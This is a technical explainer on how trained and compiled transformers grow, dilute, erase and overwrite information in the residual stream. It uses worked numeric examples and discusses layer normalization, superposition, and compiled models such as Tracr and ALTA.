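# Norm growth, erasure and overwriting in the residual stream of trained transformers

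## The residual stream, layer normalization, and what counts as freeing memory

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer adds another vector to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it serves as the model's working memory for that token. In many trained models, the length of the summed vector grows roughly exponentially from the first layer to the last, and some components add the negative of what earlier components added. Both facts affect whether old information stays in the stream to the end, shrinks to a negligible share of it, or is canceled, and whether new information takes its place.

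### Reading and writing in a pre-norm transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Every vector has the same number of entries, d, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers, each with two sublayers, then updates the vectors.

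The attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of linearly transformed copies of their vectors to the vector at its own position. The other sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Each MLP neuron multiplies the vector by its input weights to get a single number, passes that number through a nonlinear function, and adds its output weights to the vector in proportion to the result. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives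 the full formulas.

Most modern language models are pre-norm transformers, in which every sublayer performs the same update:

x ← x + f(Norm(x))

Here x is the residual stream at one position, f is the attention or MLP computation (attention also reads the normalized streams of earlier positions), and Norm is a normalization step. The sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output, called its write or contribution, to the unnormalized original. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compute a whole layer's contribution by subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it.

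Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Some newer models, including Llama 2, use RMSNorm, which skips the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Before the learned scale and shift, either version gives every vector the same length, √d. A sublayer therefore receives the stream's direction but not its length, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) give it the same input.

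The original transformer was post-norm, with the update x ← Norm(x + f(x)), so normalization acts on the stream itself and rescales every old write together with the new one. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) showed that pre-norm models have better-behaved gradients at the start of training and can do without the slow learning-rate warm-up that post-norm models need. A pre-norm model normalizes only the copies of the stream that sublayers read, and the final stream before the prediction. At any depth the stream is therefore the embedding plus every write so far, each with a weight of exactly one. The update has no forgetting factor to shrink old writes. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a design that adds a separate memory with a learned forgetting factor.

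Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding a vector v to the stream at some layer does not just shift the final stream by v, because every later sublayer computes its write from the altered stream. Subtracting an old write from the final sum is therefore different from running the model without that write.

### The memory-management conjecture

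The comparison with memory comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If a neuron in layer 3 computes something that a head in layer 20 uses, the result has to travel through the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel between components, across both layers and positions. Components can keep their information separate by writing to different subspaces (sets of directions within the stream's d dimensions). Information stays in its subspace unless another layer actively deletes it. Because the number of dimensions is fixed, they behave like limited storage.

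Elhage and colleagues expected the stream's dimensions to be in very high demand. One MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model there are 100 times as many neurons as dimensions before that point, and 100 times as many after it. Attention heads add to this demand. In the small models of the 2021 paper, the 12 heads in a single layer have 64 dimensions each, which together equal the full width of the stream. The researchers conjectured from this that some neurons and heads do "memory management" by reading what another layer wrote and writing its negative, which clears those dimensions for other components to use.

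"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) describes two patterns in the weights of trained models which suggest that some components may delete information from the residual stream. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so a neuron that detects a direction also subtracts it. Some attention heads attend mainly to their own token and have a combined weight matrix with large negative eigenvalues, so they return certain directions with the sign flipped. The paper notes that these components might delete information only under certain conditions, rather than to free memory in general.

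Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, followed up on the hint about neurons by studying 12 newer models. "Enrichment" neurons, which add more of the direction they detect, dominate the early-middle layers in all 12, while later layers lean towards "depletion" neurons, which subtract it. Their classification also includes conditional depletion, where a neuron subtracts one direction only if a second, unrelated direction is present, which is close to what the 2021 caveat describes. However, weights alone show only what a neuron would do with a given input, not whether anything is later written into the space.

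The large number of neurons also doesn't show that the stream is full. It shows that demand for space could be high, but a neuron that stays near zero on a given token needs no room there. Elhage and colleagues themselves found that in wide models the token embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most dimensions available to other layers.

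### One example in two dimensions

Suppose a two-dimensional stream starts at (0, 0). An early component writes b = (3, 0), where the 3 is an estimate of how many brackets are open at this point in a piece of code. A later component writes (0, 4) for some other purpose. The stream is now (3, 4), and its norm (Euclidean length) is 5.

The second write diluted the bracket count. The count is still there in full, but it is a smaller share of the whole stream. A component that reads the stream scaled to length 1 would have read 1.0 in the first coordinate before the second write and would read 0.6 after it. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) makes the same distinction between content that a layer removes and content "merely buried under later writes".

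If the residual stream is (3, 4), a component can erase the 3 by reading it and adding (−3, 0), which leaves (0, 4). Adding only (−1, 0) erases part of it and leaves (2, 4). In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) define erasure as a process in which one component writes to the stream, other components read and use what it wrote, and an erasing component then reads it and writes a negative version. They found attention heads that fit this description in a four-layer model.

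Overwriting erases a value and writes a new one in the same subspace. Suppose a later layer revises the bracket estimate from 3 to 2. It subtracts the 3 and adds a 2, a net write of (−1, 0), which returns the stream to (2, 4).

Memory counts as freed only if the new value belongs to a different variable. For example, one component erases the bracket count, which leaves (0, 4). Some layers later, another component writes (2, 0) to record the line's indentation, and a later head reads that number to choose the next token. The stream is (2, 4) again, but its first coordinate now stores the indentation instead of the bracket count.

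Suppression means lowering a token's logit, whether or not this removes anything stored in the stream. Suppose the logit of some token equals the second coordinate, now 4. A write of (0, −1) lowers it to 3 and leaves the bracket count unchanged. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head that does this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which helps the correct word, "war". The current prediction directs the head's attention to the earlier "love", but what the head writes comes from that earlier position. A suppressing write may also cancel part of what other components wrote. If the 4 in the example came from components that predicted the token, then (0, −1) removes a quarter of what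 they wrote. If the stream had still been at (3, 0), the same write would have lowered the logit from 0 to −1 without cancelling anything.

Researchers mostly use two measures to tell such cases apart. Cosine similarity, (a·b)/(‖a‖‖b‖), compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and 1 for identical ones. Csordás and colleagues compute it between each write and the stream it is added to. If features lie at right angles to one another, zero means that the write adds a new feature, a negative value that it erases one, and a positive value that it strengthens one already present. The projection ratio of Janiak and colleagues, (a·b)/‖b‖², measures how much of b is present in a. If a is the stream and b is an early write, the ratio is 1 when the write is fully present, 0 when it is absent and negative when the stream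 has a component in the opposite direction. If a is instead a later component's write, a ratio of −1 means that this write removes b entirely.

| Case | Later write | Stream afterwards | Projection ratio of stream onto b | Cosine of later write with the stream it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 1 | 0 |
| Full erasure | (−3, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 | −0.6 |
| Partial erasure | (−1, 0) | (2, 4) | 0.67 | −0.6 |
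| Overwriting, 3 becomes 2 | (−1, 0) | (2, 4) | 0.67 | −0.6 |
| Freed memory | (−3, 0), then (2, 0) | (2, 4) | 0.67 | −0.6, then 0 |
| Suppression | (0, −1) | (3, 3) | 1 | −0.8 |

The projection ratio does not detect dilution. The cosine is most negative for the suppressing write, even though that write leaves the bracket count intact. Partial erasure, overwriting and freed memory all end with the same stream vector and projection ratio, so no measurement of that final vector alone can distinguish them.

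### Three conditions for freed memory

A claim that a model freed memory therefore needs more than a negative number. Three conditions have to hold:

1. Later components can no longer read the old value. Across inputs with different numbers of open brackets, the first coordinate has stopped varying with that number.
2. The same subspace later carries another variable, so that the coordinate now varies with, say, the indentation.
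3. The model uses that variable. The usual test is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one internal activation during a run and watches what changes. If swapping in the coordinate from a differently indented line does not alter any later computation, the number is there but idle.

Erasure alone meets only the condition about reading. It may sharpen a prediction or correct an error without the space being reused later. An overwrite that updates the same variable doesn't free the space either, since that variable still occupies it. A value that is no longer needed also takes up its dimensions until some component cancels it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports small two-layer models in which the first attention output becomes redundant once the following MLP has processed it. Deleting it from the stream at that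 point removed nothing the answer depended on, but the deletion was done by the experimenters rather than by a component of the model.

In practice, the condition about reading is a matter of degree. A component with large enough weights can still read a residue of 0.1 in the first coordinate, provided that other writes do not disturb that direction by more than 0.1. The amount of disturbance depends on how the model arranges its variables in the residual stream.

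### Superposition and the meaning of "the same space"

The example gives each variable its own axis, but trained networks probably do not. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not all perpendicular, is called superposition. High-dimensional spaces can hold many features this way because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, the features interfere with each other, since each active feature also registers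 as a slight activation of its neighbours. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same trade-off, with interference increasing as more features share the space.

Superposition gives reasons both for and against the 2021 conjecture. A stream in superposition can carry more variables than it has dimensions without clearing any of them, as long as few are active at once, which weakens the case that deletion is necessary. But every stale value left in the stream adds interference, so clearing it could help even when no new variable needs exactly that direction.

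Superposition also makes these measures less reliable. In the pentagon, two corners that are not neighbours lie 144 degrees apart. Suppose the bracket count lies along one corner, as b = (3, 0), and an unrelated component writes its own feature with strength 3 along a corner 144 degrees away. Its write is about (−2.43, 1.76), and the projection ratio of that write onto b is −0.81. By this measure, the component appears to have erased four fifths of the bracket count, although it may never have read it. Strict erasure requires the negative write to depend on the old one, which only an intervention on the old write can show. Csordás and colleagues list superposition among the limits of their cosine measure for a related reason, and add that when a write mixes erasure with a new feature, the measure shows only the erasure.

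It is also hard to identify "the same space". The residual stream has no natural axes, because rotating it, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore can't inspect a numbered slot before and after, as they could in a computer's memory, and have to pick a direction or subspace from the weights or outputs of some component. If a later variable lies at 72 degrees to the old one, the cosine between them is 0.31, and whether that counts as reusing the old space or using a new one beside it depends on the researcher's threshold.

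## What the arithmetic of addition implies for norm growth and deletion

Each layer changes the residual stream only by adding a vector to it, which limits how the stream's norm can grow and how precisely a layer can delete something from the stream.

### Growth from a single write

If x is the stream and u is the write, the squared norm after the write is

‖x + u‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·u + ‖u‖²

Let r = ‖u‖/‖x‖ be the size of the write relative to the stream, and let c be the cosine between the two. Dividing by ‖x‖² and taking the square root gives the growth factor:

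‖x + u‖ / ‖x‖ = √(1 + 2rc + r²)

A write lengthens the stream if it is at right angles to it (c = 0) or points the same way. The stream shrinks only if c is below −r/2. Full erasure in the bracket example meets this condition. Adding (−3, 0) to (3, 4) gives r = 0.6 and c = −0.6, so the growth factor is 0.8 and the norm falls from 5 to 4.

Very different writes can produce the same growth factor. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the GPT-2 family, the norm grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer through most of the model. These are some of the ways a layer could produce that factor:

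| Cosine of write with stream | Relative size r | Angle by which the stream turns | Projection ratio of new stream onto old stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (aligned) | 0.045 | 0° | 1.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 4° | 1.04 |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 0.30 | 17° | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.08 | 64° | 0.46 |

A write aligned with the stream raises the norm by 4.5% if its own norm is 4.5% of the stream's, and it leaves the stream's direction unchanged. An orthogonal write has to be almost seven times as large to produce the same growth, and it turns the stream by 17 degrees. At a cosine of −0.5, a write that raises the norm by 4.5% also cancels more than half of the old stream. The norm can therefore grow even while a lot of the stream is being erased.

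The aligned and orthogonal cases are easy to confuse. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) expands the squared norm correctly and describes the updates as "approximately aligned" with the stream, but then uses the growth factor for orthogonal updates, √(1 + ‖f‖²/‖r‖²), where f is the update and r is the stream. For aligned updates, the factor would be 1 + ‖f‖/‖r‖. Either formula gives exponential growth if ‖f‖/‖r‖ stays constant with depth, so the slip doesn't affect that conclusion, but it does affect any estimate of how large the updates are.

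### Three growth regimes

The growth over many layers depends on how r and c change with depth.

If the writes are independent and equally large, the cross terms average to zero and the squared norms add. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain norm growth, since L independent writes of length 1 sum to a vector of length about √L. The next write multiplies the norm by √(1 + 1/L), which is 1.41 after one write, 1.05 after ten and 1.005 after a hundred, so the norm keeps growing but by a smaller fraction each time.

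Independence is a strong assumption, because all layers read the same stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, by Figliolia and Millidge (2026), notes that early in training, when layer outputs point in roughly the same direction as the embedding, the norm can grow about linearly with the number of layers. Some alignment can also survive training. *Loop-μP* (2026) studies transformers that run the same layers several times. After full training, writes from different passes still had positive cosines with one another, except in pairs that included the final pass. With a cosine of only 0.1 between every pair, 48 unit writes sum to a norm of 16.5, compared with 6.9 if they are independent.

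If the norm of each write is instead a fixed proportion of the current stream's norm, and its cosine to the stream is also fixed, the stream's norm grows by the same factor at every layer, and therefore exponentially. *Beyond BatchNorm* (2021) derives an example for residual networks, from which transformers took the additive update. If each branch outputs a signal with the same variance as its input, the variance of the sum doubles at every layer, growing as 2^L. In the notation above, r = 1 and c = 0, and the norm grows by a factor of √2 per layer.

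In a pre-norm transformer, layer outputs do not automatically grow in proportion to the stream, because normalization gives every sublayer an input of the same norm. Figliolia and Millidge tried to restore the proportion by multiplying each layer's output by the current scale of the stream. Layer outputs were often strongly correlated with their inputs, so each layer multiplied the stream's norm by a factor that was usually above one at the start of training. These factors compounded, so the norm grew exponentially and training became highly unstable.

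The first and last norms alone can't reliably separate these regimes. Starting from an embedding of length 1, 48 independent unit writes give a final norm of 7, and 48 steps of 4.5% growth give 8.3. The shape of the curve is more informative, because on a logarithmic plot exponential growth is a straight line while √L growth flattens out.

Writes that oppose the stream strongly enough to shrink it are unlikely to arise by chance. Figliolia and Millidge argue that addition is biased towards growth because successive writes in a high-dimensional space are unlikely to keep having the negative projection needed to offset it. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.025. A write with r = 0.30 shrinks the stream only if its cosine with the stream is below −0.15, which is six times as far from zero. If the stream's norm falls over several layers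 of a trained model, those layers have very probably learned to write against the stream.

### Why later layers need larger writes

As the stream grows, a write of fixed size changes the stream's direction less. An orthogonal write of length 1 turns a stream of length 1 by 45 degrees, a stream of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, and a stream of length 100 by 0.6 degrees. Later sublayers receive only the direction, so the same write influences them much less when the stream is long.

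Franke and colleagues conclude that a later layer has to write larger vectors to stay effective. If the first L layers have written independent unit vectors, the stream has length √L, and layer L + 1 needs an output of about that length to overwrite it. But a write that large breaks the assumption of unit writes. The stream now has length √(2L), so the next layer needs a write of that length for the same effect, and so on. If every layer has to turn the stream by the same angle with orthogonal writes, r must stay constant and the norm grows exponentially rather than as √L, even if the angle is far smaller than a full overwrite would require.

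Overwriting one variable takes a much smaller write than overwriting the whole stream. If the stream is (3, 400), a write of (−3, 0) erases the bracket count completely. An erasing write only has to be as large as the old value, regardless of the stream's norm. A new value, however, has to grow with the stream's norm if later components are to read it at the same strength.

The larger outputs have to come from trained parameters. *MoEUT* (2024) points out that late layers must produce them despite their normalized inputs, which is hard when the model uses the same circuit at both early and late depths. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also discourages large outputs. Some architectures limit norm growth instead, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several such designs at depths of up to 512 layers.

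### Rescaling the stream

The length of the residual vector alone makes almost no difference to a pre-norm model's output. If we multiply the embedding and every write by 10, each sublayer still receives the same normalized input, and the final normalization removes the factor before the prediction. The only difference comes from a tiny constant that normalization layers include to avoid division by zero.

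Multiplying the stream by 10 at only one point weakens the effect of later writes. The next sublayer still receives the same input and produces the same write, but that write is added to a vector ten times as long. Adding (2, 0) to (3, 4) turns the stream by 14 degrees, while adding it to (30, 40) turns it by only 2 degrees. The effect of a write on later layers depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream.

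Exponential growth acts like the forgetting factor that the pre-norm update lacks. If a model's stream grows by 4.5% per layer, we can divide the stream by 1.045 after every layer and scale the later writes down to match without changing the model's predictions. The stream then has constant length, but every old write fades by 4.3% per layer. A write's size relative to the stream halves in about 16 layers and falls to 12% of its initial value after 48.

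All old writes fade at the same rate, so norm growth cannot remove a stale value while keeping a useful one from the same layer. Only an erasing write can do that. The ratio between two old writes also stays the same, so growth does not reduce the interference from one when a component reads the other.

### Deleting a value with fixed weights

Suppose an earlier component wrote a vector v, and a later linear component has to delete it. The eraser reads the normalized stream, in which v appears as v/s, where s is the stream's scale (its norm, ignoring constant factors). To cancel v exactly, the eraser would have to multiply by −s, but its weights are fixed. If training has tuned them to a typical scale s₀, the eraser writes −(s₀/s)v, which leaves

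v − (s₀/s)v = (1 − s₀/s)v

If the scale s is 10% above its expected value s₀, 9% of v remains. If s is 10% below s₀, the eraser overshoots and leaves −0.11v. If s is twice s₀, half of v remains. If s is less than half of s₀, the eraser leaves a reversed residue larger than v, which is a worse result than leaving v alone.

The scale depends on everything else in the stream. Suppose an eraser in the bracket example has weights tuned to s₀ = 5, the length of (3, 4). It fully deletes the 3 when the other coordinate is 4. If the other coordinate is 6, the norm is 6.7 and the eraser leaves 0.76 of the 3. If it is 0, the norm is 3 and the eraser writes −5, which leaves −2. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) identifies this as a general property of pre-norm. Pre-norm scales every subspace by the same factor, so a linear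 component can read one subspace without interference from the rest only if the norm of the whole stream is constant.

An attention head that acts as an eraser has another source of error, because the share of its attention on the relevant token can vary. If that share is 0.9, the head removes only a fraction 0.9 × s₀/s of v.

In an ordinary transformer, this problem comes from variation between tokens and texts at the same depth. Growth with depth doesn't cause it, because each layer has its own weights, which training can fit to the typical scale at that depth. Figliolia and Millidge make the same point about writes in general, that a pre-norm layer can match the stream's norm only on average, so it undershoots on some tokens and overshoots on others. Reusing the same weights at several depths makes the problem worse. If the stream grows by 4.5% per layer, an eraser tuned to layer 10 leaves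 36% of v when the model uses it again at layer 20.

Even so, imprecise deletion can be much faster than dilution. Without an eraser, the stream would have to grow elevenfold to reduce v's relative size to 9%, which takes about 54 layers at 4.5% growth per layer. If a second eraser also leaves 9% of what it reads, less than 1% of v remains after both. But deletion requires the model to devote some of its components to erasing that particular value.

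### How predictable the scale is

A fixed eraser's accuracy depends on how much s varies. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured norms in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 40 prompts each. The standard deviation was only 2.3% to 3.6% of the mean, so a well-tuned eraser would typically leave a residue of a few percent. But all the prompts called for a one-token answer, and norms may well vary more in ordinary text.

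Menary and colleagues trained small models to do addition and bounded the spread of norms at ±20% for 90% of cases. At the edges of that range, a fixed eraser would leave 17% of v or overshoot by 25%. Exact deletion needs the right magnitude, but an attention head can find the right token as long as that token still gets the highest score. When the researchers perturbed the norms by up to about 10%, attention that had been focused on one token moved to a different one in only about 1% of cases.

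The first token of a text is a much larger exception. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token's norm in GPT-2 models is typically close to ten times that of other tokens. An eraser tuned to the other tokens would leave about 90% of v there. But the first token can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same special token, the stream at that position is always identical. The scale is then predictable, and a component that recognizes the position could use the correct one.

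Baroni and colleagues also replaced the variable scale in GPT-2's normalization layers with a fixed average. Replacing it everywhere at once damaged the models irreparably, but replacing it one layer at a time, with further training in between, raised the loss on filtered text by only 0.03 to 0.10. The first token's norm, which reached about 3,600 in the models with normalization, stayed between roughly 300 and 500 in the modified one. The researchers had added a training penalty on uneven norms, but they saw the same change without it. The result shows that GPT-2 models can learn to work with a fixed scale. Because the models changed in the process, it doesn't show that the scale was predictable in the original models.

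A model could also make the scale more predictable by keeping a large constant vector in the stream. Suppose the rest of the stream varies in length between 3 and 5, or ±25%. Adding a constant vector of length 10 at right angles to it gives a total length between 10.4 and 11.2, or about ±3%. Guda notes that in real models, a few coordinates with very large values contribute heavily to the norm but stay roughly constant across inputs, so they could have this effect. However, a large constant vector also makes everything else a smaller share of the stream.

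### What a nonlinear layer can add

An MLP can delete some values exactly without receiving the scale as input. Suppose v is either absent or equal to (3, 0), and let y be the first coordinate of the normalized stream. Two neurons compute ReLU(4y) and ReLU(4y − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first output minus the second is 0 when v is absent. When v is present, the difference is exactly 1 at any scale up to 12, because y is then at least 0.25. If the first neuron's output weights are (−3, 0) and the second's are (3, 0), together they write (−3, 0) when v is present and nothing when it is absent.

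The same approach fails for a value with many possible sizes. After normalization, a bracket count of 2 in a stream of scale 4 and a count of 3 in a stream of scale 6 both become 0.5, so that number alone does not determine whether the layer should subtract 2 or 3. The layer also needs some information about the scale s. If the stream contains a constant 1 in a known coordinate, that coordinate becomes 1/s after normalization. Dividing 0.5 by 1/s recovers the count, and an MLP can approximate this division over a limited range.

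Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, use a constant this way in their mathematical constructions. They store a number z as (z, 1, −z, −1), so that normalization changes the vector's length but preserves the ratio between z and 1. They also prove that exact deletion is possible in an idealized pre-norm transformer. If a stored vector has length 1, an MLP sublayer can read it unchanged and subtract it. Otherwise, a later layer can recompute the vector and subtract it.

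Both proofs rely on a mask that selects part of the stream before normalization, so the rest does not affect the scale. Standard pre-norm has no such mask, so repeating a computation is less exact because the copy receives its inputs at a different scale from the original. This makes exact deletion harder, but the arithmetic does not rule it out if the scale is predictable, the value has only a few possible sizes, or the stream contains a reference that lets a nonlinear layer work out the scale.

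## How compiled and hand-built transformers allocate and reuse the residual stream

A compiler computes the weights of a compiled transformer from a human-written program and assigns every variable a place in the residual stream. Researchers therefore know in advance what each direction stores, whereas in a trained transformer they have to infer it. Some compilers never reuse a dimension, while others overwrite the same dimensions at every layer.

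### From a RASP program to a residual stream

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable has one value for each position in the text. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` holds h, e, l, l, o and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. An elementwise operation computes a new variable from values at the same position, as an MLP does. For example, `3*indices` is 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. A select operation marks which positions each position should read, and an aggregate operation averages a variable over the marked positions. Together, select and aggregate correspond to an attention head.

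Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights in six steps:

1. Trace the program and draw a graph with one node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take, given a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length.
3. Translate each node separately, elementwise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads.
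4. Assign these components to layers, so that each one runs after the components it depends on.
5. Build the residual stream by giving each variable its own subspace, at right angles to all the others.
6. Assemble the weight matrices.

Step 5 gives each variable a subspace "reserved for its sole use throughout the entire network". If layer 1 computes a variable and only layer 2 reads it, the variable still keeps its dimensions until the last layer. The width of the stream is therefore the total space that all variables need, rather than the most they need at any one depth. Compilers for ordinary processors usually reassign a register once the program has finished with its value, but Tracr has no such step.

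Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model has a 14-dimensional stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input: the token, its position, a marker for the beginning of the text, and a constant 1 that components can use as a bias. The other two hold the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

Only the middle two of the model's four sublayers do anything. The first MLP writes 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is "x". The second attention sublayer has one head, which spreads its attention evenly over the tokens so far and writes the average of `is_x` into `frac_prevs`. For the text "xacx" the results are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. No component reads `is_x` after that, but it stays in the stream.

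Every write in this model goes into an empty subspace, so it is orthogonal to the stream and the norm can only grow. At the last position of "xacx", the norm starts at 1.73, rises to 2 when the MLP writes `is_x`, and ends at 2.06. Every old write keeps a projection ratio of 1. Dilution has no effect because Tracr omits layer normalization, so each component reads the stored values at their original size.

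### Reusing the is_x dimension

The model could store `frac_prevs` in the dimension that `is_x` no longer needs. The existing head would write its average there, and a second head in the same sublayer would attend only to its own position and write −`is_x`. Heads in one sublayer all read the stream as it was before any of them wrote, so the first head can still use `is_x` while the second one removes it. For "xacx", the shared dimension would change as follows:

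| Token | Old value (`is_x`) | First head's write | Second head's write | New value (`frac_prevs`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| x | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The stream now needs 13 dimensions instead of 14. This meets all three conditions for freed memory.

Without layer normalization, the second head reads `is_x` at its true size, so a fixed weight of −1 removes it without scale errors. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, never gives a weight of exactly 1, but the error can be negligible. If the current position scores 100 higher than every other position, the other positions together receive less than 10⁻⁴² of the head's attention in a text of this length.

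The second head is unnecessary, because the last MLP is idle. If the first head adds `frac_prevs` to the old `is_x`, the dimension holds their sum. The last MLP can then recompute `is_x` from the token and subtract it. Tracr's lack of reuse is therefore a design choice rather than a limit of transformers. Reuse would save only one dimension in this program, but it would save more in programs with many intermediate variables.

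The example also shows that a measurement could easily miss reuse. At the first "x", the two heads write 1 and −1, so the sublayer's total write is zero and the stream does not change, even though the dimension has switched from one variable to another. The deletion is visible only if each head is measured separately, in which case the projection ratio of the second head's write onto the old `is_x` write is −1.

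### Compressing Tracr models

Lindner and colleagues also tested how far they could shrink the stream. They trained a matrix W to map the original stream to fewer dimensions and kept all other weights fixed. Every component read and wrote through the same W. The training loss compared the final output and each layer's output with those of the original model.

The compressed `frac_prevs` model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and got worse below 6. In a version with 8 dimensions, the input for "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had dimensions of their own, although the first two, which carry the same information, shared some space. W dropped the inputs for "a", "b" and "c", which the program does not need to tell apart. It stored the positions in overlapping directions, a form of superposition that does little harm because only one position is active at a time.

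None of this saving came from reusing space at different depths, and the setup could not have produced such reuse. Every layer used the same W, so each variable had the same direction at every depth. If W gave `is_x` and `frac_prevs` the same direction, the output would read their sum, because none of the fixed components subtracts `is_x`. The loss also rewarded matching the original model, which never deletes anything. Lindner and colleagues mention using a different projection for each layer, which would let a variable's direction change with depth. But some component would still have to cancel the old write, so the experiment would also have to train the components.

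A second compressed model, for the sorting program `sort_unique`, reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed around 0.8. The compiled model stores each token's target position as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for that position and 0 elsewhere. The compressed model appears to store the position as a number in a single dimension instead, even though training could change only W. A compiler's choice of layout is therefore weak evidence about the layout an ordinary trained model would use.

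### Trained programs with a new address for every output

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers on data instead of compiling them. They constrained the weights so that they could convert each trained model into a readable Python program. One constraint requires every component to append its output to the stream at a new address, which is equivalent to adding it to dimensions that were previously zero.

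If every variable has k possible values, a model with L layers of H attention heads needs a residual stream of width (2 + L × H) × k, where the 2 accounts for the token and its position. With four layers of eight heads and ten possible values, the width is 340, compared with 20 for the input alone. Each head appends a one-hot vector of norm 1, so the stream's norm grows from √2 to √34, or from 1.4 to 5.8, which is the square-root growth that independent writes of equal size produce.

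Friedman and colleagues report that their models learned reasonable solutions to tasks such as sorting and named entity recognition, on par with standard transformers of comparable size. Some useful computation therefore works without deletion, provided that the stream can widen with every head. The architecture did not allow deletion, so the result does not show whether a model would learn to keep everything if it could delete. The researchers used separate addresses for readability, since information is hard to trace between components when several heads write to the same subspace.

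### Updating variables in a loop

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so a component cannot write to a new address on every pass. To change a variable, the model must replace its old value.

ALTA, a language and compiler from Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), supports such loops. One of its programs checks whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Every position stores a `parity` bit and a `done` flag, and only the first position starts as done. On each pass, attention copies the left neighbour's two values into `parity_left` and `done_left`. If the neighbour is done and the current position is not, the MLP combines the two parities and marks the position as done. The correct answer reaches the last position of an N-token sequence after N − 1 passes.

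ALTA's MLP has one hidden unit for each rule of the program. The unit outputs 1 if all the rule's conditions hold and 0 otherwise. To change a variable, it writes −1 to the entry for the old value and +1 to the entry for the new one. This is the update when both parities are 1, the neighbour is done and the current position is not:

| Entry | Before | MLP's write | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parity` = 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
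| `parity` = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| `done` = 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| `done` = 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| `parity_left` = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `parity_left` = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| `done_left` = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `done_left` = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The MLP overwrites `parity` and `done`, but it only erases `parity_left` and `done_left`, so that attention can write to them on the next pass. If the MLP left an old `parity_left` of 1 in place and attention then added a 0, both entries would contain 1 and the variable would have two values at once. Four of the program's seven rules do nothing except clear these two variables. Attention later writes the same variable back into each subspace, so the MLP and attention together overwrite the old value rather than free the space for a different variable.

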